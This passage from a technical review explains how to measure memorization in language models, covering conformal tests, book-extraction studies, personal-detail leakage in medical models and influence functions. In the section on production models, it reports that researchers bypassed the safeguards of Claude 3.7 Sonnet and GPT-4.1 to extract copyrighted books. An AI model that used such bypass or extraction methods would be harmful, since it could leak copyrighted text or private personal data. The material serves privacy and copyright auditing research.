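The same mistake is harder to notice with other prompts. In 2024, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed using a computer to search for a prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and treating the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the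 basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words of the remark. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

### The conformal test

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues proposed a general way to decide when a score is high enough. Their conformal test compares the score of a suspected training passage (the candidate) with the scores of N controls. The auditor first fixes the model, the prompts, the decoding method, the score and the acceptable FPR, called α. The auditor then scores the candidate s and all the controls in the same way and computes

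p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If p(s) is at most α, the auditor concludes that the model memorized the candidate.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model memorized a certain discharge letter. As controls, it has 999 comparable letters that were not in the training data, and it accepts an FPR of 1%. If three controls score at least as high as the suspected letter, the p-value is (1 + 3) / 1,000, or 0.004, and the hospital can conclude that the model memorized the letter. Twelve such controls would raise the p-value to 0.013, which is above the 1% limit. To meet that limit, the letter has to score above the tenth-highest control. The lowest possible p-value with 999 controls is 1/1,000, so the hospital can't test at an FPR of 0.05%, however high the letter scores.

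A non-member drawn in the same way as the controls will pass with probability at most α, by the same counting argument as in the rank test for canaries. Random drawing makes all ranks equally likely for a canary, but here their being equally likely depends on how well the auditor matched the controls to the candidate. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make false alarms rarer.

The guarantee has several conditions and limits:

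- **Matching.** If the candidate were a non-member, its score would have to look like one more draw from the controls' scores.
- **A fixed procedure.** An auditor who tries twenty prompts on the suspected letter and keeps the best score has to do the same for every control.
- **An average over control sets.** Some sets of 999 controls happen to produce a lower threshold than others. If the hospital drew its controls independently, it can be 95% confident only that the true FPR for its particular set is below about 1.6%.
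- **One candidate at a time.** If the hospital tests 2,000 letters that the model never trained on, it should expect about 20 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, it could test at most 50 letters with these controls, and each would have to outscore all 999.

The model may still have memorized a letter that fails the test, since another prompt might lead the model to produce it. The test needs no special rule for "repeat after me" prompts, because the controls then score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and almost nothing passes.

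### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They drew 5,000 random passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix, and the suffix was either 10 or 50 tokens long.

| Result | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
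|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| FPR of greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability that a member must exceed at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Share of members above that probability, minus the FPR | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding appears to extract ten times as many passages. But the false positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate, so a study that tested only members would have overstated memorization. Many short continuations are so predictable that the model must assign one a probability close to 1 before the score is evidence of memorization. The comparison becomes nearly useless with even shorter suffixes. When the suffix was a single token, the model predicted it correctly for 65% of members and 58% of controls.

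With 50-token suffixes, the standard test instead misses memorized text. Almost no control sequence gets a substantial probability, so a training sequence stands out even if the model would produce it only once in 100,000 attempts. Greedy decoding misses most of these training sequences, finding 0.74% compared with 2.64% for the calibrated test. The calibrated figure is a lower bound because it covers only memorization that this prompt and score can detect.

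A similar comparison sampled from the whole vocabulary and left out contaminated controls. At a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1%, the calibrated rate rose from 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 11.4% for the largest. Each model had its own threshold, so the larger model's better general text prediction doesn't explain the difference. But at an FPR of about 0.1%, the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models had the same rate, 3.7%.

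### A census of four books

How much of one novel a model memorized can't be measured with a rate for random Wikipedia passages, so Cooper and colleagues used a census, which scores every passage in a book. They moved a 100-token window along the text in small steps, so that each sentence fell into many overlapping windows, and scored the second half of each window given the first. To set a threshold, they did the same for a control book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They excluded quotations from older text, took the highest remaining score, and rounded it up to the next power of ten.

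They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, which was in its training data:

| Book | Control | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
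| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | One passage | None |

The census doesn't include a false positive rate, because the overlapping passages of one book aren't independent draws from a population. The last column is a substitute. Most of the memorized text in the first three books scores at least 100,000 times higher than anything in the controls, so a somewhat stricter threshold would change little.

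*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the training data like the others, but the model shows almost no sign of having memorized it. The book's scores are indistinguishable from those of Finder's later book. The one passage above the threshold is weak evidence of memorization, because the highest-scoring passage could have come from either book even if the model had memorized neither. A publisher who found that a model had memorized *The Da Vinci Code* therefore couldn't assume that it had also memorized the rest of the publisher's catalogue.

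### How many queries a passage needs

A threshold of 10^-21 is so low that text can pass it and still never appear in the model's output. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 / p. The table applies the formula to 50-token passages:

| Average probability per token (geometric mean) | Probability of the passage | Attempts needed | Time at 1,000 attempts per second |
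|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 38 | 0.04 seconds |
| 90% | 0.5% | 580 | 0.6 seconds |
| 80% | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 210,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| 60% | 8 × 10^-12 | 3.7 × 10^11 | 12 years |
| 38% | 10^-21 | 3 × 10^21 | 97 billion years |

The last row is the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. A 50-token passage is as predictable as anything in the control book when the model gives each correct token an average probability of 38%. Extracting the passage within 100,000 attempts requires an average of about 81%. Between these two values, the memorization is measurable, but sampling won't reveal it. Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* falls in this range.

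Counting near-verbatim matches, with up to five token edits, raises the share of the book extractable within 100,000 attempts from 12.3% to 18.7%. With unlimited attempts, the near-verbatim share is 51.5%, lower than the verbatim share of 68.5%, because the near-verbatim score is only a lower bound and misses many improbable versions.

The number of attempts needed to extract a passage also depends on the attacker's access. Someone who has the weights can use beam search, which keeps many promising continuations at each step instead of drawing one at random. With about as much compute as 20 random attempts per passage, Cooper and colleagues used beam search to recover 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that random sampling would not have produced within 100,000 attempts. An auditor who reports that text is "not extractable" should therefore state the assumed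 budget, decoding method and access.

### The dispute over text absent from the training data

Some researchers doubt that extraction is evidence of memorization. Their best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who deleted sequences from the training data and retrained the models. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences, so a model's ability to complete a text doesn't prove that the text was in its training data.

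Cooper and colleagues point to the near-copies that remained in the data and also reply that any extraction claim depends on the procedure and baseline used. A completion that can't be interpreted under one procedure doesn't undermine a claim calibrated against controls under another.

The researchers deleted only sequences that the original model could already complete, which are a tiny and unusual part of the data, so the 40% is also not a false positive rate. For randomly chosen Wikipedia controls, greedy decoding with 50-token suffixes had a false positive rate of only 0.04%.

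The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as a member than about the evidence. The predictable patterns among the completions, such as counting in Roman numerals, show why controls must be as predictable as the candidate. Such a pattern would pass the conformal test if the controls were ordinary prose, but not if they were other counting sequences.

### The dispute over "Alignment Whack-a-Mole"

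The other dispute concerns a much larger claim, made in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), that fine-tuned chat models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 passages for each summary. They counted a word of a book as reproduced if it was part of a run of at least five consecutive words that also appeared in any of these passages. The longest unbroken match had more than 460 words.

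Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text that the models had already memorized in earlier training. Their evidence is that models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels reproduced about as much of the book as those fine-tuned on Murakami's, while models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced much less.

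A. Feder Cooper, who also led the work on the conformal test, responded in September 2026 with *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a lot of memorized text. But Cooper objects to the coverage figures for two reasons.

The first problem is that five matching words are too few to show memorization. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in almost any novel, and the method has a model generate about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gives it many chances to produce such phrases. A single match also counts everywhere the phrase occurs in the book. The software splits "don't" into two words, so some five-word matches contain fewer than five actual words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported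 coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

Cooper's other reason is that the prompts can leak the answer. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the book's text, following the order of each excerpt at about half its length. Suppose a book contains the sentence "Anna locked the shop and walked home along the river", and the summary reads "Anna, having locked the shop, walks home; her way runs along the river." A competent writer could easily reconstruct the original sentence from this summary. Liu and colleagues discard any run of five words that also appears in the prompt, but the summary and the sentence share no run that long, so if a model did the same, all ten words would count as memorized.

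Cooper's critique also notes that the paper didn't report how long the matches were. A version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that reports these lengths supports much of the criticism. In the tests on authors unrelated to the fine-tuning data, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. Matches of 50 words or more contained 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the average book. The claim largely holds for a few famous books, however. Matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* with GPT-4o, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

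That version also describes two controls, which compare the tested books with unrelated books and with the text that the models generated for those unrelated books. Liu and colleagues report that chance matches in these controls are well below their main results. The controls can detect matches caused by common phrases, but not leakage from the prompts, because the prompts for an unrelated book contain no summary of the tested book. Detecting leakage would require the control that Cooper asks for, which runs the whole procedure on later books.

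The existing comparisons give only a rough idea of what that would show. Given the same kind of summaries, GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% coverage, so words leaked through the summaries don't by themselves produce high coverage in an ordinary chat model. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, its coverage rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues treat this as a marginal gain, but Cooper points out that in the main results the same figure would count as memorizing a fifth of the book. The 19.4% could also overstate the false positives, because this kind of fine-tuning may bring out some memorized text. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a 90-word match after it.

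Liu and colleagues also found that the coverage of each book was strongly correlated across the three models (0.90 or higher), which they attribute to shared training data. But all three models worked from summaries of the same books, so predictable prose or revealing summaries could produce a similar correlation. The researchers also searched more than eight trillion tokens of web text and found no exact copy for 90% of the matches longer than 150 words. This is better evidence about the source. It suggests that the developers trained on whole books and not just on quotations, although an exact search misses altered copies.

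Even accurate coverage figures would be of little use for judging whether extraction is practical. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. Someone would also need the book itself to write the summaries, pick out the matching fragments and put them in order.

### Books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a stricter measure on commercial chatbots. They supplied a short passage from the beginning of a book, tried to obtain the rest, and counted only text that matched the book nearly word for word, in the right order, in blocks of at least 100 words. The experiments took place in August and September 2025, so all four models are now more than a year old. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

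| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards to extract text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not from the other two models. They recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

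These were exceptional cases, and most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. None of the four models got past the first step for *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and a more intensive procedure recovered more text from it.

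The developers haven't published their training data, so the claim that the books were in it rests on the length of the matches. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and no model continued it closely enough to pass the first step. One control book can't establish a low false positive rate, and this one never went through the full procedure. But a model that had not trained on *Harry Potter* would have almost no chance of producing thousands of its words in order from a short opening passage. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* showed familiarity with the story, using the right characters and events, but contained no matching block long enough to count as extraction.

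## Telling recalled personal details from guessed ones

Suppose a chatbot correctly gives Maria Lindqvist's email address as maria.lindqvist@northbridge.org. If the prompt mentioned her name and her employer, the Northbridge Clinic, the model could have guessed the address from the usual format, even if no training document contained it. A mobile number can't be derived from a name and employer, so a correct one is much better evidence of memorization.

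Models memorize contact details. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes how researchers used ordinary queries in 2021 to extract names, phone numbers and email addresses word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. But a count of correct details can include lucky or well-informed guesses.

### Cue-resistant memorization

In January 2026, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argued that a correct detail is evidence of memorization only if the prompt doesn't already give most of it away. They call memorization that passes this test cue-resistant, and they measure what the prompt gives away with a cue score:

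c(s, p) = length of the longest run of characters that s and p share / length of s

Here, s is the personal detail and p is the prompt, both in lower case with spaces and punctuation removed. For phone numbers, only the digits count. For email addresses, the researchers drop the ending (such as ".org"), score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and average the two scores, weighted by length. If the prompt is "Maria Lindqvist works at Northbridge Clinic", her email address has a cue score of 1. The researchers then compute the hit rate, the share of details that the model reproduces, among details with a cue score below a threshold such as 0.5.

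One study tested three multilingual models on almost 49,000 sets of personal details from the models' training data, in 32 languages. Each set contained a name, an email address and a phone number. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before the detail, and the models used greedy decoding.

| Model size (parameters) | Emails reproduced | Average cue: reproduced / missed | Phone numbers reproduced | Average cue: reproduced / missed |
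|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 1.08% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.23% | 0.85 / 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.19% | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| 560 million | 0.23% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.03% | 0.89 / 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the hit rates fall to nearly zero in all the languages. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. Half of the largest model's 118 correct numbers were French, where such near-duplicates were common.

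Prompts that gave only a person's name, or a name and one other contact detail, produced even fewer hits. The largest model got 172 email addresses right, or 0.06%, and 143 of these were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. It also got 12 phone numbers right, all of them Russian, but in each case the email address contained the digits.

As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same tests on 16,826 sets of personal details from outside the training data. At each cue level, the models reproduced these about as often as the details they had trained on, which is the best evidence that they were guessing.

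"Nearly zero" still leaves a few cases that matter to the people concerned. The largest model reproduced an English phone number with a cue score of 0.20 and a Swedish one with a score of 0.33. Unless those numbers follow some pattern, the model is very unlikely to have guessed the missing digits.

The cue score can also be too high or too low. If Lindqvist's address were mlq82@northbridge.org, nobody could guess the first part, but the long domain name would raise the score to 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the address. An auditor can avoid this problem by scoring only the part that the prompt doesn't reveal. A name in Cyrillic script shares no characters with an address in Latin script, so the score is close to zero even if the model only has to transliterate the name.

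Luo and colleagues also asked the models to list phone numbers without naming anyone in the prompt. About 0.28% of the largest model's answers, or 2,074 numbers, were real. The researchers consider this negligible, but this rate should also be compared with the rate expected from random guessing. If the training data held ten million of a country's three billion possible numbers, a random guess would match one of them 0.33% of the time.

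These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, with designs based on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The study also left out fine-tuning, which is how a hospital would usually train a model on its own records. So its results don't show that current chatbots, or models fine-tuned on private data, memorize few personal details.

### Prior-aware memorization

A cue score compares characters, so it can't detect that a name is simply common. The prior-aware test of Tiwari and colleagues uses the model's own probabilities instead. A continuation s of an opening p counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

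P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to produce the continuation often enough that someone could extract it. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 1% for four-token names and 0.01% for 50-token passages. In the second condition, P(s) is the average probability of s after 5,000 openings sampled at random from the training data. For each model, they set n to the average ratio for continuations known to be easy to predict.

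Suppose a model trained on court papers continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" 2% of the time. After five random openings, the probability of "John Doe" is 0.1%, 2%, 0.4%, 0% and 1.5%, which averages 0.8%. The ratio of the original probability to this average is 2.5, so if n is 10, "John Doe" meets the first condition but fails the second. The name of a witness, "Oswin Tarrant", might also have a probability of 2% after one particular opening but average 0.0002% after random ones. That ratio is 10,000, so the name counts as memorized.

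The evidence that this ratio tracks counterfactual memorization is limited but encouraging. The correlation of 0.71 comes from 50 pairs of openings and names in Wikipedia text, tested on a 124-million-parameter model. Tiwari and colleagues also trained more than 350 small models on different mixtures of exact copies and loose variants that shared 20% of their tokens with the original. Both measures rose as exact copies replaced variants. They recommend using the ratio to rank items, since training on an item can also raise its probability after other openings.

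In the largest Llama and OPT models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share that failed was highest for short names. Even among passages that appear only once in The Pile, about 40% failed.

One published example raises doubts about the scale of the scores. The name of Watergate special prosecutor Leon Jaworski has a ratio of 3.0. If it also met the 1% condition, the model would produce his name after about one in 300 random openings, which seems far too often. The 90% figure depends on where the threshold falls on this scale, and the threshold does not guarantee a particular false positive rate.

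The test can also miss a detail that the model memorized. Suppose a surgeon's private mobile number appears at the foot of every tenth letter in a hospital's training data. The model may produce the number after many different prompts, so the ratio is low and the number counts as common. But nobody could have guessed it, and the leak is worse than one that requires a particular prompt, because almost anyone could get the number. Near-copies cause a related problem. Tiwari and colleagues treat learning from loose variants as generalization, while Shilov and colleagues found that similar sequences can add substantially to memorization.

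Finally, the test prompts the model only with the text that came before the detail in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues did not study adaptive prompting, in which an attacker keeps changing the prompt to bring out a detail, and they say their test does not establish a limit on what such an attacker could extract. They also tested only base models, which had no further training for chat.

### Comparing a detail with its alternatives

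An auditor can also keep the sentence fixed and change only the personal detail, much as in the rank test for canaries. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, compare the true value with other values of the same type, such as other phone numbers:

score = log P(true value | sentence) − log (average P(alternative | sentence))

Researchers trained Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters on sentences full of personal details, then tested whether various scores could pick out the true values. After one pass over the data, the existing membership scores had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.53. A version of a new score that ignores the text before the detail did best, with an AUC of 0.62 for the one-billion-parameter model. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 11% of the true values.

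Some of this signal may come from guessing. The alternatives were random values from elsewhere in the data, so the true value could fit its sentence better. The tests worked best on details such as a person's sex, a compass direction or a currency code, which can be easy to infer from the rest of the sentence. Satvaty and colleagues suggest these are easier because they have few possible values. The scores improved with more passes over the data, so the models probably memorized some details as well. Comparing these models with the original Pythia models would help separate guessing from memorization.

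For Lindqvist's address, suitable alternatives would include m.lindqvist@northbridge.org and lindqvist.maria@northbridge.org. A stranger's address would be too weak a comparison, because a model could favor the real address just by matching it to Lindqvist's name. The suitable alternatives are still imperfect, because one format may be more common than another. The artificial biographies in Hubble avoid this problem because the researchers chose the details themselves.

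### Models trained on medical text

Medical text contains many details that a model can guess. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The model then reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Reviewers checked these against the patients' notes.

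This count has no baseline. Some of the names belong to doctors who sign reports, and the name of a doctor who signs hundreds of them is easy to predict. Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 30 identifiers that the automatic tool had missed, but 23 of these were only the patient's sex, which a model can guess half the time. They found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of alcohol abuse, which are more worrying but could also include guesses.

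The study uses the model before fine-tuning as its baseline for copied text. With 500-token prompts, the share of outputs that copied at least 30 consecutive tokens rose from 7.2% before fine-tuning to 28.2% afterwards. This baseline is a weak control, though, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the hospital's templates and habitual phrases. The 2,000 patients whom the researchers had held back to test diagnostic accuracy would have been better controls.

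Stopping training early may not prevent this kind of copying. In a related model, copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

*The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2026) compares small models trained on 10,000 medical texts in English, Spanish, French and Italian. The texts came from a public corpus of translations, so the study measures memorization of medical writing rather than patient records.

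| Language | Distinct passages extracted with five-word prompts | Counterfactual memorization scores | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Under 1,000 | Mostly near 0, some up to 0.10 | 0.569 |
| Spanish | Over 6,000 | Over 95% below 0.02 | 0.497 |
| French | About 1,200 | Mostly near 0, a few above 0.15 | 0.521 |
| Italian | Over 8,000 | Mostly near 0, some up to 0.10 | 0.553 |

Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to the languages themselves. For example, Italian had the most repetitive wording in their corpus. But they used a different pretrained model for each language, and four languages are too few to separate the effects of grammar, repetition and model.

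The Spanish results show why extraction counts need controls. The researchers extracted over six times as many passages in Spanish as in English, yet Spanish had the weakest signs of memorization on the other two measures. The Spanish model may have been completing stock phrases. But the researchers extracted text from generators and ran the other two tests on classifiers, so the comparison can't confirm this.

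### Models trained on health records

Some medical models train on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of written notes. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, November 2026) tested such a model on patients inside and outside its training data. The model had 49.5 million parameters and trained on the records of 228,508 hospital patients.

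For one test, the researchers chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a diagnosis of depression. They prompted the model with the shortest opening of each record that would single out the patient among those in the training data, making sure that it didn't mention depression. The model then generated 20 continuations per patient. They repeated the test with patients who had no such diagnosis. The table shows the share of continuations that included depression:

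| Patients | In the training data | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Among held-out patients, the model predicted depression 4.8 percentage points more often for those who had the diagnosis, a difference that must come from clinical inference. The difference was not measurably larger for patients whose records were in the training data. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to predict 100 consecutive codes, and its accuracy for training and held-out patients differed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

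Canaries revealed some memorization that the depression test missed. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record, so the label could not be predicted from medical knowledge. The model's AUC for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. They also deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and its AUC was 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorization.

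The depression result therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe. The prompts were very short, and the generated text sometimes ended before the point where the diagnosis appeared in the record. The model is also much smaller than the medical text model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested, which revealed more about patients in its training data when the prompt included appointment details.

Tonekaboni and colleagues propose a test for auditors who have no held-out patients. The auditor changes a personal detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age, and checks whether the model still predicts the sensitive diagnosis. If a small change in age makes the prediction disappear, they conclude that the model memorized the patient. In one case, the model predicted hepatitis C and made similar predictions for patients of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

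This test is less reliable than a comparison with held-out patients. Some medical risks change sharply with age, and a model may identify a memorized patient from the rest of the record even when the age is wrong.

Judging by eye whether a prompt justifies a diagnosis is even harder. Tonekaboni and colleagues accept that a model could guess HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell. They flag as possible memorization a prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little more than a history of falls. But falls and heavy drinking often occur together, so the model may have guessed that diagnosis too.

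### Why a correct guess can still do harm

If a chatbot tells an employer that an applicant has a psychiatric diagnosis, the applicant loses the same privacy and may lose the job whether the model recalled the diagnosis or guessed it. Such guesses can be accurate. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with the first 50 codes of patients' records, leaving out any that directly revealed a mental-health condition. For 202 patients, the model predicted such a condition in more than 30% of its continuations. Of these patients, 72% had one, compared with 6% of all patients. The study doesn't show how many of these predictions came from memorization.

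Wrong guesses also do harm, because a reader could mistake them for recalled records. In the depression test, the model attributed depression to held-out patients without the diagnosis in 12% of continuations. If about 12% of all patients have the diagnosis, as in that dataset, only about 16% of the continuations that mention depression would be about someone who has it.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that common details raise fewer privacy concerns because the person they describe can plausibly deny them. This argument is reasonable for a name like John Doe, but less so for a diagnosis that the model gets right 72% of the time.

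The choice of remedy depends on whether the model recalled a detail or guessed it. Deleting a patient's record may remove a memorized diagnosis, but the model can still guess it from what it learned about other patients. To prevent that, a developer would have to restrict what the model says about individuals or who can use it.

An audit should report two figures for each kind of sensitive detail. The first is how far the model's accuracy for people outside its training data exceeds the base rate, which measures inference. The second is how much more accurate the model is for similar people inside the training data than for those outside it, which measures memorization. A model with no measured memorization can still infer too much to be released, whether or not it passes legal tests of anonymity.

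## Tracing a behaviour to one training document or to many

An auditor may be worried about a model's behaviour without having a particular passage in mind. For example, a chatbot that tells patients to stop taking their tablets may word the advice differently each time, so the auditor has no specific text to extract or document to test for membership. The auditor can instead use training data attribution, which means looking for the training data that made the advice more likely.

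### Influence functions

Nobody can afford to retrain a model without each of millions of documents in turn, so an influence function estimates each document's effect from a single trained model. It answers the question of how much an output's log probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose an output, such as "Stop taking the tablets", and compute how fast its log probability changes as each of the model's parameters changes. These rates form the output's gradient.
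2. Compute the same kind of gradient for the model's loss on the training document.
3. Estimate how far the parameters would move if the document counted for more. They move in directions that lower the document's loss, but only a little where the loss on the whole training set curves upward steeply.
4. Combine this movement with the output's gradient to get the change in log probability.

As a formula,

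influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where f is the output's log probability, L(x) is the loss on document x, ∇ marks a gradient, and H (the Hessian) is the table of curvatures of the training loss.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, which don't interact, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The gradient of the output's log probability is (2, 1), and the gradient of the document's loss is (−3, −0.5). Each unit of extra weight on the document moves the parameters by 3/10 = 0.3 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the document's influence is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 1.6. The second parameter contributes more, despite its smaller gradients, because the rest of the data constrains it less. If the document is one of 1,000 with equal weight, removing it would lower the output's log probability by about 1.6/1,000 = 0.0016.

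The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. The method also estimates each document's effect separately, so it can't detect when two documents matter only in combination.

### Concentrated and spread-out influence

A model has probably memorized a document if that document influences an output far more than any other and the output repeats something specific from it. The model is probably generalizing if thousands of documents each contribute a little and the same ones also influence answers to similar questions. Near-copies of a passage split its influence between them, which can make memorization look like generalization, so an auditor has to group them before judging.

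Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two patterns. They scored five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

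| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of other documents in the training data found at least one of the intermediate steps, but those documents were not among the 500 most influential. For slope questions, the influential documents often explained the method in code or formulas. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

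Individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, which also suggests generalization. In the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence on factual answers across more documents, but they also say the result could be noise. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely only on how concentrated the influence is and also needs to read the top documents.

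If the models learned arithmetic from a few rare documents outside the sample of five million, the study would have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, given how relevant the top documents were. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, which could matter more in an audit of a chatbot's manner or advice.

### Checking the scores

Ruis and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect cause and effect by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random documents. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but their main results are about pretraining.

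Later research has raised doubts about using influence scores to find the source of a fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a comparison in which a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that supported a fact. The two methods are meant to find somewhat different documents, since a document can state a fact without having taught it to the model. Models can also recall some facts when the relevant names never occur together in the training data, perhaps because the answer is common or follows from related facts.

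*Under the Influence* describes a different problem with tracing behaviours. Scores based on the loss for one output tend to pick out examples on the same general subject. For the chatbot's advice about tablets, the highest-scoring documents might include any text about medicines, whether its advice was good or bad. Researchers can get closer to the behaviour by measuring influence on the model's internal representation of a trait, such as malice or flattery, rather than on one output. *Concept Influence* (2026) tests this approach by ranking the fine-tuning examples, removing those at the top or bottom, and retraining to see whether the trait becomes weaker or stronger.

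### Separating weights by loss curvature

Other methods look for memorization in the model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated weights the model uses for many texts from weights it uses for only a few. If a model has memorized a passage, small changes to certain combinations of weights, called directions, sharply increase its loss on that passage. The loss is then highly curved in those directions. But different passages depend on different directions, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat in each one.

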